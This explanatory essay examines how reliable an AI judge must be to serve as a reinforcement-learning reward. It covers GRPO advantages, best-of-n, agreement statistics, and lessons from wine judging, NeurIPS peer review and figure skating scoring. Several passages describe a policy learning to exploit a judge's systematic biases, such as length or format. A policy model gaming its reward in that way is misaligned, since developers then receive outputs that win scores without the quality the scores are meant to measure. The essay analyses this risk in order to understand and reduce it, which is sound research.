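# How Reliable an AI Judge Must Be to Serve as a Training Reward

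## How a judge becomes a reward, and how its errors are measured

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. For mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code against tests. Essays and medical advice rarely have an answer key, so developers increasingly use a second language model to score them. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model or person that scores its outputs is called the judge. A judge is reference-based if it is given the correct answer along with the one it scores, and reference-free if it is not.

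The true reward is the score an output would get from an error-free judge. Real judges deviate from it in several ways, some far more damaging than others. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of scoring errors in reinforcement learning and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. If that is right, a developer can learn little from a figure like "90% accurate" about whether a judge is fit to train on.

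### From a score to an update

A common training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It starts from one question. The policy samples several different answers to it, 64 in DeepSeek's case, which is possible because a language model picks each word partly at random. The judge scores every answer. The algorithm then converts each score into an advantage:

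advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can change the policy, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the policy. The process then repeats with the next batch of questions.

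GRPO's predecessor, PPO, needs a separate network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO estimates it from the scores of the other answers in the group, so an answer counts as good only relative to other answers to the same question. This is why, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often sample far more answers per question with GRPO than with older methods.

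Suppose only the first answer in a group of four is right, and a judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If every verdict is correct, the group's scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The table shows what happens when one or two verdicts change.

| Verdicts | Answer 1 (right) | Answer 2 (wrong) | Answers 3 and 4 (wrong) |
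| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct: 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Answer 2 passes by mistake: 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Answer 1 fails by mistake: 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both mistakes: 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

One wrong pass weakens the push toward the right answer by about two fifths and gives the wrong answer a push equal to what remains. This reinforces everything in the wrong answer, including whatever phrase or format led the judge to pass it, so the next group is likely to contain a little more of it. One wrong fail has a milder effect here, because it makes all four scores equal and the policy learns nothing from the question. Groups with equal scores are common even when the checker makes no mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi describe a variant of GRPO, DAPO, that filters them out.

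Suppose a judge that gives marks out of ten scores four answers 9, 7, 7 and 5, and a harsher judge scores them 7, 5, 5 and 3. The advantages are identical (+1.41, 0, 0, −1.41), because subtracting the mean removes any harshness that applies equally to the whole group. But scores of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9 also produce exactly those advantages. If those small differences are only noise in the judge's scoring, the policy still gets a full-size update in an arbitrary direction. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in this last case +0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1.

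Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a judge's scores and requires no training. The policy samples n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the procedure selects for a high judge score. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains something that earns it undeserved full marks, and no other answer gets full marks. The chance of selecting such an answer is 1% with one sample, 15% with 16 and 47% with 64. The judge is equally accurate in each case, but taking the highest score from more samples makes its errors more likely to determine which answer is kept. Training goes further than best-of-n because it also changes how often the policy produces such answers.

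### What a score is made of

Educational measurement has a standard way of taking a score apart, under the name generalizability theory. Where classical test theory has a single error term, this theory splits the error by source, and *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to human and machine raters of a Chinese language exam. For a judge whose scores serve as a reward, the useful split is:

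score = true quality + leniency + taste + noise + shared error

Leniency is how high or low a judge scores in general. Taste is the judge's own response to particular kinds of item, such as giving extra credit for bullet points or confident wording. Noise is the variation in scores when the same judge scores the same item again. Shared error is the part of a judge's error that other judges also make.

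The first four terms correspond to a textbook model. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) gives it as the sum of a population mean, the item's true deviation from that mean, the rater's bias, an interaction between rater and item, and a residual. The fifth term is missing from that equation because the scores can't reveal it. If every judge overrates an essay by the same amount, the scores can't distinguish it from a better essay.

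Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, broke down the variance in scores from twelve language models that each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times. Differences between essays accounted for 56.7% of the variance, differences in the models' leniency for 16.7%, the interaction of judge and essay for 14.3%, and noise between repeated scorings for 7.8%, with small remainders for the essay topics. The most lenient model scored 30 points above the human reference on a 1,000-point scale, and the harshest scored 189 points below it. Any error that all twelve models share is included in the 56.7%.

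The order in which these shares matter for training differs from the order in which they appear. Leniency, the largest error, cancels out of the group comparison as long as one judge gives graded marks to the whole group. It affects the comparison when different judges score different members of a group, or when the reward is a pass or a fail, because a lenient judge passes bad answers and a harsh one fails good ones. Taste and shared error affect the comparison whenever the answers differ in the feature the judge responds to.

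| Part of the score | Scoring again with the same judge | Adding a second judge | Comparing with an answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leniency | hidden | visible as a gap between the averages | visible |
| Taste | hidden | visible where the two tastes differ | visible |
| Noise | visible | visible, but mixed with taste | visible, but mixed with taste |
| Shared error | hidden | hidden | visible |

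Separating a judge's consistent preferences from random variation takes several judges and several runs of each. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the full design on simulated data, with three models scoring 120 written requests by learners of English under four wordings of the instructions, five times each, for 7,200 ratings. When a single model with a single wording is compared only with its own repeated runs, its reliability appears to be about .93, where 1 is perfect. Once the choice of model and wording counts as a source of error, the reliability of one rating falls to .74. Running the same setup five times raises it only to .78, whereas four calls spread over two models and two wordings reach .88.

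Kishore also gave all three simulated models a shared bias toward longer responses. They added 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of extra words, and the simulated human raters did not. The reliability figures did not reveal this bias, and the models' average score still correlated at .88 with the human average. If anything, the bias made the models look more reliable, because the analysis counted the extra spread between long and short responses as real differences in quality. Kishore detected the bias only by regressing the gap between model and human scores on length, which required having human scores and already suspecting that length mattered.

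Noise is random error that, among answers of the same true quality, doesn't depend on any feature of the answer. An error is systematic if it recurs whenever the question or answer has a certain feature, such as when a judge overrates answers with bullet points. A systematic error is exploitable if it favours the answer and the policy can learn to produce the feature that triggers it.

### Putting numbers on reliability

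Intra-rater reliability is how closely one judge repeats its scores on the same item. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different judges agree on the same item. Validity is how closely the scores track the quality they are meant to measure. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that validity requires an external criterion, and that studies of image quality often have none, so they report reliability instead. Reference-free judging of open-ended text has much the same limitation.

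For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items. It has two main versions:

consistency = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of taste and noise)

absolute agreement = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of leniency + variance of taste and noise)

Consistency measures whether judges rank the items alike, and absolute agreement measures whether they give the same marks. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both, since consistency well above agreement shows that some raters are more lenient than others. Sunkavalli's variances give 0.72 for consistency and 0.60 for absolute agreement. In the same data, the reliability of one model scoring the same items repeatedly is about 0.91. None of these three reliability figures measures validity. The models'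 correlations with the human marks ran from .47 to .56, though noise in the human marks lowers them somewhat.

An intraclass correlation also depends on how much the items vary in quality. If quality has a variance of 1 and taste and noise together have a variance of 0.25, consistency is 0.8. If the same judge scores items whose quality has a variance of only 0.25, consistency falls to 0.5. In training, the judge compares a group of answers by one policy to the same question, and these will often be closer in quality than the items in a mixed test set. A reliability figure from the test set therefore probably overstates how well the judge can rank answers within a training group.

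For verdicts in categories, such as pass and fail, plain percentage agreement is misleading because two judges can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two judges' shares for each category, summed over the categories. If two judges agree on 86 of 100 answers and each passes 50, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.72. If each judge instead passes 90, chance agreement is 0.82, and the same 86 agreements give a kappa of 0.22. Kappas from test sets with different pass rates are therefore not comparable. Cohen's kappa handles two judges. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels by counting the share of judge pairs that agree. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) derives Fleiss' kappa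 step by step.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On a numerical scale, Krippendorff's alpha weights disagreements by the square of their size, so an 8 against a 3 counts 25 times as much as an 8 against a 7. It works for any number of judges, and *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) found that its estimates stayed stable even after half of the ratings were deleted at random. Its weakness here is that it does not separate systematic bias from random error, as Geijer and colleagues point out.

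All of these compare scores with other scores. With an answer key, a pass/fail judge has a true positive rate (the share of good outputs it accepts) and a false positive rate (the share of bad outputs it accepts). The false negative rate, the share of good outputs it rejects, is 1 minus the true positive rate. Youden's J combines them:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss. It is also 0 for a judge that accepts every answer, even if 90% of the answers in the test set are right and the judge is therefore 90% accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of about 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, for a J of about 0.90. Random errors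 multiply the training signal by J, but J does not measure whether the wrongly accepted answers share a feature.

A judge can be perfectly reliable without being valid. Suppose five of ten answers are right, and a judge passes the five longest, of which two are right and three are wrong. It gives the same verdicts every time, so its kappa with itself is 1. But its true positive rate is 2 in 5 and its false positive rate is 3 in 5, so J is −0.2, slightly worse than tossing a coin. A second judge that also passed the five longest would agree with it perfectly. Sunkavalli found a milder form of this in real judges. Setting the models' sampling temperature (which controls randomness) to zero made one fully deterministic and removed much of the noise in others, but it changed each model's average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

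### What averaging can buy

The standard remedy for an unreliable judge is to average several. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the result, where r is the reliability of one judge and n is the number of judges:

reliability of the mean = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For four judges with a reliability of 0.5 each, this gives 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, and nine such judges reach 0.9. A reliability of 0.5 means that error and quality have equal variance, say 1 each. Averaging four judges leaves the quality variance at 1 and cuts the error variance to 0.25, so the reliability is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8.

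That cut to a quarter requires the judges' errors to be independent. Textbooks usually derive the formula for parallel measurements, which here would mean equally good, interchangeable judges. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, prove that for long tests, random draws from a large pool are enough instead of parallel measurements. But their proof still assumes uncorrelated errors, and language models that learned from overlapping data may well violate that assumption.

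Suppose half of each judge's error variance is shared. Averaging four judges now leaves an error variance of 0.5 + 0.125, and the share of the variance that reflects quality is 1 / 1.625, or 0.62 instead of 0.8. Adding more judges cannot raise this share above 0.67. Someone who estimates reliability from the judges' agreement will overestimate it, because shared error raises agreement just as quality does. The judges correlate with one another at 0.75, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.92 for the panel.

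Spearman–Brown, kappa and similar statistics describe a judge on a fixed set of items. That suits a wine competition, which uses each score once and where an undeserved medal doesn't change the wine. DeepSeek trained on about 144,000 questions. One pass through them at 64 answers each requires about nine million scores, and each score can affect what the policy writes next. How reliable must a judge be when training keeps searching for whatever raises the score?

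## How consistent wine judges and peer reviewers are

A few wine competitions and one large academic conference have tested their experts by having them judge the same thing more than once. The results help set expectations for AI judges, because developers often check AI judges against human scores, which are themselves unreliable.

### Testing wine judges with hidden replicates

The best-known test took place at the California State Fair. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed its results from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges was served 30 wines together, including sets of three glasses poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year.

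*Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years* (Pucilowski, 2019), by the fair's former chief judge, describes how the consistency check worked. Staff picked four wines at random for each panel and gave every judge three glasses of each, in random order among the other wines. Judges knew that someone was checking their consistency, but not how. Only one of the three glasses of each wine could win a medal.

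Three glasses from one bottle have the same true quality, and a judge brings the same leniency and taste to all of them, so any differences between the three scores are noise. This lets the test isolate intra-rater reliability. The judge must not know that the glasses hold the same wine, because a judge who recognised it could repeat the first score. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, notes that palate fatigue, the previous wine's aftertaste and exposure to air can all make scores for identical wines differ, so the isolation isn't perfect. But these factors also affect a winery's chance of a medal, so it seems fair to count them as noise.

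About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. Pucilowski adds that in eight to ten years of testing, no judge gave identical grades within all four sets of three glasses. One panel gave a Chardonnay's official glass a double gold, which requires a gold from all four judges, while their scores for the other two glasses averaged a silver minus and a bronze plus. This is only an anecdote, but four independent judges would rarely all make the same large error on one glass. Something may have influenced them together, possibly the discussion after each round of silent scoring, when judges at the fair could change their marks.

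For each panel, Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance, which splits the spread in scores by source. Wine quality alone explained the awards in only about half of the panels. In the rest, something else, such as differences between the judges, had a measurable effect.

The scores were still far from random. Bodington (2017), in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, looked at four tastings with hidden replicates. About a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency and two thirds within two ranks, which would be unlikely by chance. Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, compared 54 judges who had rated 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with the others', but about 10% of judges did no better than random ratings would. The correlations between pairs of judges were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

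Replicates can't detect an error that affects all three glasses equally. When Pucilowski first ran the competition, judges knew which region each wine came from. A panel tasting 30 to 40 Cabernets from the Napa Valley, California's most famous wine region, gave no gold medals because none of the wines seemed good enough for Napa. Those judges could have passed a replicate test and would have agreed with one another, since the same expectation applied to every glass. The fair stopped telling judges the region. Expectations can also raise ratings. In an experiment that Bodington cites, judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told that they came from California.

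### Two committees for the same papers

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes an experiment at the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs, randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. Each of these papers had at least three reviewers in both committees, and its authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee. The conference accepted one of these papers if either committee recommended it.

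Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report a larger repetition in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%). But Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out that authors withdrew 118 of the 882, and a withdrawn paper can't count as a disagreement. The table excludes those 118 papers and four that dropped out in 2014.

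| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that both committees decided on | 166 | 764 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (26.6%) |
| Rejected by both | 101 | 462 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other refused | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

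The chance row assumes that each committee accepted its actual number of papers but picked them at random. The committees did about 12 percentage points better than that in both years. They agreed mostly on which papers to reject. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, so a rerun of the conference would have had a substantially different programme.

Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes predicted 25% disagreement, Lawrence predicted 20%, and the median guess in an online forecast was around 30%. The overall rate was therefore no surprise, but the turnover among accepted papers startled people. The 2014 estimate of that turnover was imprecise because it was based on only about 43 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would keep between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers. The 2021 experiment had many more acceptances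 and found that nearly the same share, about half, would be kept.

Cortes and Lawrence also fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores. It splits each score into the quality that all reviewers see in the paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's leniency (0.24), and a remainder (1.27). The remainder mixes taste with noise, which can't be separated because no reviewer scored the same paper twice. After subtracting leniency, about half the variance in a reviewer's score is particular to that reviewer.

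The model implies a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should then correlate at 0.75, well above the observed 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence instead treat 0.50 as the prediction for the committees, and so consider 0.55 consistent with it. Applying the formula in reverse to 0.55 gives a reliability of only 0.29 for a single reviewer. Huang does the same calculation for 2021 and gets 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three.

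Reviewers agree more within a committee than across committees, probably because those on the same committee read one another's reviews and discuss the paper. Huang cites a study of another conference in which a reviewer's final score depended largely on their initial score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. If reviewers move their scores toward one another's, some of their agreement comes from the discussion and doesn't carry over to a separate committee reading the same paper.

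Nobody has repeated the experiment since 2021, and Huang, writing in October 2026, calls the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements. Huang instead estimated disagreement by building a statistical model from 134,912 public reviews of 36,113 papers at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and simulating second committees. The estimate for 2017 to 2025 is 20–25%, with no robust trend. This is probably a little low, because when Huang checked the model against the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement and the experiment had found 26.6%.

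Cortes and Lawrence warn that more agreement might not have meant better decisions. Two committees that accepted papers for their number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. For outside evidence, they looked up the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but clear, at 0.22. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and correlations tend to shrink among items with similar scores, such as accepted papers. Even so, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

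They also argue that inconsistent errors by a committee may be preferable to consistent ones. A reviewer who dislikes a certain kind of paper may get one submission rejected, but its authors can resubmit and get a different reviewer. If all reviewers share the dislike, that kind of paper never gets accepted.

### Which reforms were adopted, and whether they worked

Hodgson (2009) proposed accrediting wine judges only if they reach a weighted kappa of 0.7, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more than small ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two earlier studies would have qualified. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2013) developed a formal test, which a judge passes by giving similar awards to identical wines. "Similar" can mean the same award or a set number of neighbouring ones, and they calculated how likely a judge would be to pass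 by chance under each definition.

A simplified example shows why the definition matters. Suppose a judge picks at random, with equal probability, from no award, bronze, silver and gold. Three glasses of the same wine will get the same award 6% of the time, and will fall within two neighbouring awards 34% of the time. The chance of the second result for all of four different wines is just over 1%, so this judge would almost always fail even the looser test. But a judge who only gives bronzes and silvers will always pass it, even without tasting the wine. Pucilowski complains about judges who play safe in this way, because they are never far from the rest of the panel and never find the wines that deserve gold. A test of repeatability should therefore also check that the judge can tell good wines from bad ones.

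Hodgson and Cao applied their test to judges at a major competition. Few passed, and many who failed had long careers in the wine industry. Hodgson and Cao came to doubt that experts can judge competitions consistently. If experts can't, certifying individual judges would achieve little.

For a time, the State Fair screened its judges. Lake Tahoe News' *South Lake Tahoe restaurateur judges state fair wine competition* (2013) describes a sensory exam, run by the University of California, Davis, that applicants had to pass. The exam doesn't seem to have made the judges consistent, given how they did on the hidden replicates. By 2019 the fair had dropped the exam, according to Pucilowski, who also describes the replicates as a past practice. Bodington wrote in 2021 that a few competitions still test their judges, and that a programme to monitor the 54 judges in that study was under way.

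According to Pucilowski, no judge stayed in the most consistent 15% year after year, but those in the bottom 15% tended to remain there. His conclusion that there are no "Super Judges" may be too strong, because four wines a year is a small test. A judge with a 70% chance of reaching the top group each year would have only a 6% chance of doing so eight years running. Identifying the best judges would take many more repeats, but a competition could improve its panels by not inviting the worst ones back.

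Larger panels are the other obvious remedy. If two wine judges correlate at 0.5, the middle of Bodington's range, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of four judges' scores a reliability of 0.80. If they correlate at 0.3, the reliability is 0.63, and reaching 0.9 would take 21 judges. The formula assumes that judges' errors are independent, which was clearly not true of the Napa panel. In a study summarised by UC Davis, wine experts, three quarters of them winemakers, scored hidden duplicates on a 20-point scale. Combining three tasters' scores improved consistency for red wines, but less clearly for whites. Competitions have not moved to much larger panels. The State Fair still adds up the scores of three to five judges, according to *Wine stars and bars*, an article in the *Journal of Wine Economics*.

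NeurIPS chairs have calibrated scores since at least 2005, adjusting for reviewers who are generous or harsh. Leniency accounts for about 9% of the total variance in the figures above, so removing it raises the reliability of one reviewer's score only from 0.46 to 0.50. The 2014 conference used calibration, and each of its two committees still rejected half of the papers the other accepted.

Adding reviewers should help more, though with diminishing returns. In Huang's simulations, going from two reviewers to four cuts disagreement by 5 to 8 percentage points. Most papers at NeurIPS 2021 seem to have had four reviews, compared with a minimum of three in 2014, yet disagreement was no lower. This is no evidence that larger panels helped, and only weak evidence against them, because the conference also changed in other ways over those seven years. Beygelzimer and colleagues also warn that a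 more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. The same should hold for best-of-n with a large n.

Cortes and Lawrence suggest a different reform, in which reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and the program committee decides how to weigh the scores. Some apparent disagreement about quality may come from reviewers weighting these criteria differently. Separate scores would make that source of disagreement visible, which averaging does not.

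### What to expect of a machine judge

The unreliability of human scores limits how well any AI judge can appear to do. If human errors are random, a perfect judge's correlation with a human score is the square root of that score's reliability. A perfect judge would therefore have a correlation of only 0.55 with the scores of a reviewer whose reliability is 0.3. It could reach 0.77 with the average score of a 2021 NeurIPS committee. A correlation of 0.5 with single human ratings may therefore come from an excellent judge or a mediocre one. A correlation well above the limit would be suspicious, because the judge would have to be predicting the reviewers' errors as well as the quality of the work.

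Matching human consistency is a low standard. In *APRES* (2026), committees of language models disagreed with one another less often than the NeurIPS committees did. But the models may share biases, so their greater agreement doesn't show that they chose better papers.

Hodgson's wine judges were more consistent about what they disliked than about what they liked, and review scores correlated more strongly with citations among rejected papers than among accepted ones. If AI judges have the same weakness, they will be better at filtering out bad answers than at picking the best of several good ones. Best-of-n sampling requires telling good answers apart, and so does training once most of the policy's answers are decent.

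The NeurIPS figures also come from a system with 1,474 reviewers. Each reviewer has particular preferences, but authors don't know who will review their paper, so for them the effect of those preferences is mostly luck. A single AI judge applies the same preferences to every answer, and the policy gets thousands of chances to learn them. A reliability of 0.5 could therefore be tolerable at a conference but dangerous in a reward, if most of the other half of the variation in scores comes from individual preferences.

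## How figure skating and gymnastics reformed their judging

Unlike authors at NeurIPS, athletes in judged sports know in detail how they will be scored, and they can spend years building their routines around the rules. Judges may also want a particular country to win. Figure skating has rewritten its rules several times since 2002 to deal with both problems, and gymnastics has built a statistical system to monitor its judges.

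### The 2002 scandal and the new scoring system

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, a Russian pair won gold over a Canadian pair. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then said her country's skating federation had pressured her to score the Russians higher. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a duplicate gold medal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions*.

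Judges at the time marked skaters on a scale that went up to 6.0. In June 2002 the International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's governing body, adopted an interim system with 14 judges, in which only nine judges' marks, chosen in secret, would count. The Los Angeles Times' *Some Movement Toward Reform* quotes Sally Anne Stapleford, who chaired the ISU's figure skating technical committee, as saying, "It wasn't how we calculated judges' marks that was the problem." She also worried that with nine judges counting, five could decide the result.

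The permanent replacement came in 2004, and the ISU's *Special Regulations & Technical Rules* (2008) describes it. Officials called technical specialists identify each element of a programme, such as a jump or a spin, and a published table gives it a base value in points. Each judge then grades how well the skater performed it, using one of seven grades. The table converts the grade into points, which raise or lower the base value. Judges also mark broader qualities, such as skating skills and interpretation, on a scale from 0.25 to 10.

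This leaves a judge less to decide. A judge who wants to help a skater can't credit a double jump as a triple, and can only raise many small marks for execution and style. As further protections, the computer dropped the highest and lowest mark for each item and chose at random which judges' marks would count, and the published score sheets concealed which judge had given which mark.

Officials changed these protections repeatedly. In 2004 they raised the maximum panel size from 10 judges to 12, according to the sports news service Sportcal. In autumn 2008 they cut panels at the main championships to nine to save money, and did the same for the 2010 Olympics, according to The Washington Times (2009). The ISU's *Special Regulations & Technical Rules* (2012) does not include the random draw, and the national federations voted to end anonymity in 2016.

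| | Judges on the panel | Judges drawn at random | Marks left after trimming | Names shown with marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 2004 | 12 | 9 | 7 | no |
| From autumn 2008 | 9 | 7 | 5 | no |
| 2012 rules | 9 | no draw | 7 | no |
| After the 2016 vote | 9 | no draw | 7 | yes |

For a time, then, the result depended on five marks for each item, out of nine that judges had given.

### What trimming does to a biased mark

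Suppose nine judges mark a skater's interpretation as 8.00, 8.25, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75, 8.75 and 9.00. The plain mean is 8.50, and so is the trimmed mean, which leaves out the 8.00 and the 9.00 and averages the other seven. The table shows what happens when judges who thought the performance was worth 8.50 inflate their marks.

| Change to the marks | Plain mean | Trimmed mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
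| None | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| One judge gives 10.00 | 8.67 | 8.57 |
| One judge gives 9.00 | 8.56 | 8.57 |
| Two judges give 10.00 | 8.83 | 8.79 |

Trimming removes more than half of the effect of one extreme mark. It can't remove all of it, because dropping the 10.00 keeps in a 9.00 that would otherwise have been dropped. A judge who gives 9.00 instead of 10.00 gets the same result and looks much less suspicious. When two judges work together, trimming removes only about a seventh of the effect. If all nine judges overrate the skater, it removes nothing. The same limits apply to trimmed panels of AI judges.

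Trimming also discards honest marks. If only one judge notices a fault, that judge will often give the lowest mark, and the computer will drop it. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz concluded that ski jumping and especially figure skating trimmed marks too aggressively, and that this may have contributed to vote trading. In vote trading, a judge favours another country's athlete in return for a similar favour, often in a different event. Trimming could encourage this because a judge whose lone mark has little effect has more reason to look for allies.

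### Choosing the counted judges at random

Under the 2008 rules, a sealed computer program picked nine of the 12 judges to have their scores counted, with a different nine for each part of the event. Nobody was allowed to know which judges it had picked, even afterwards. The union argued that countries couldn't make deals if they didn't know whose scores would count.

Drawing nine of the 12 judges at random makes a deal less certain to work, but it doesn't reduce the average effect of a biased judge. A country that has a deal with one judge has a 75% chance that the judge's scores will count. If it needs two judges, the chance that both count is 55%. If we ignore trimming, each judge on a full panel of 12 has a weight of one twelfth. With the draw, a judge has a weight of one ninth three times out of four and zero otherwise, which also averages one twelfth. A federation that makes many deals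 over a season would therefore gain about as much as it would without the draw.

The draw also adds noise. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) describes an average of nine scores out of 12 as essentially the average of all 12 plus a random number. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging nine marks instead of 12 raises the error variance by a third, so the union used 12 judges but got the precision of nine. There are 220 ways to draw nine judges from 12, and in a close contest some of them can produce a different winner. The Yale statistician Jay Emerson found a case in which the draw had changed who won a medal. According to Zitzewitz, the union apparently responded by scrambling the order of the scores on its score sheets, which made such cases harder to find.

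Choosing judges at random before a competition can still be useful because it stops anyone from arranging who will sit on the panel. But randomly dropping some marks after all the judges have scored only loses information.

### National bias before and after anonymity

Zitzewitz measured bias by comparing the scores judges gave their compatriots with the scores other judges gave the same performances. In both ski jumping and figure skating, judges favoured athletes from their own country. In ski jumping, the other four judges scored those athletes very slightly lower, so having a compatriot on the panel gave an athlete no advantage. In figure skating, the other judges also gave a skater higher scores than in events where the skater had no compatriot judging, and most of the skater's advantage came from these judges. Skaters even did better when a compatriot was judging a different event,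 which is hard to explain without vote trading.

If most of the advantage comes from the rest of the panel, removing the compatriot's mark will leave most of that advantage in place. The other judges' marks are also less likely to stand out, so trimming will often leave them in.

The apparent fairness of ski jumping's judging may not have lasted, or may never have been large. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, examined every World Cup, World Championship and Olympic competition from the 2010/11 season to 2016/17. They confirmed that judges favoured compatriots, but found no significant difference in how the other judges scored those athletes. This is evidence against vote trading, but it also doesn't reproduce the compensation that Zitzewitz saw. The bias was sizeable for some countries. Russian judges gave compatriots 0.22 style points more than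 other judges did, according to Science Norway, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the marks for a single jump.

The case for anonymity resembles the case for a secret ballot. If nobody can see how a judge voted, the judge can agree to a deal and then break it, and a federation can't check whether the judge obeyed its instructions. But journalists, athletes and statisticians can't check the votes either. Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, tested which effect was stronger and found that bias grew by about 20% after the union introduced anonymity.

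Anonymity may not have caused all of that increase, since the scoring system and the panels changed in the same period. But several of those changes should have reduced bias, which makes the increase more striking. Evidence from basketball gives some support for openness. One study found that NBA referees were biased against players of another race, and a later study found that the bias disappeared after the first was publicized.

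The union didn't apply anonymity everywhere. Under the 2008 rules, the Junior Grand Prix used every judge's scores and published them with the judges' names. Judges were anonymous at the Olympics and the top championships, where outsiders had most reason to look for bias. In 2014 the union's congress voted 30 to 24 in favour of ending anonymity, with two abstentions, but the proposal failed because it needed a two-thirds majority, the skating writer Smith reported. It passed two years later, according to IFS Magazine.

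### Who appoints the judges

Zitzewitz attributes much of the difference between the two sports to how they choose judges. Ski jumping's international federation picks the Olympic judges and tended to pick the least biased ones, while figure skating left the choice to national federations, which tended to pick the most biased. These selection practices also affected smaller competitions. Skating judges showed more bias there than at major events, while ski jumping judges showed less, probably because they didn't want to spoil their chances of an Olympic appointment.

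Judges who owe their appointments to a national federation still have a reason to please it, and no part of the scoring system, including how the computer averages the marks, changes that. Hersh reported in *Feckless ISU members vote to keep allowing indefensible judging conflict of interest* that in 2018 the union's members removed from their agenda a proposal to stop presidents of national federations from judging major events.

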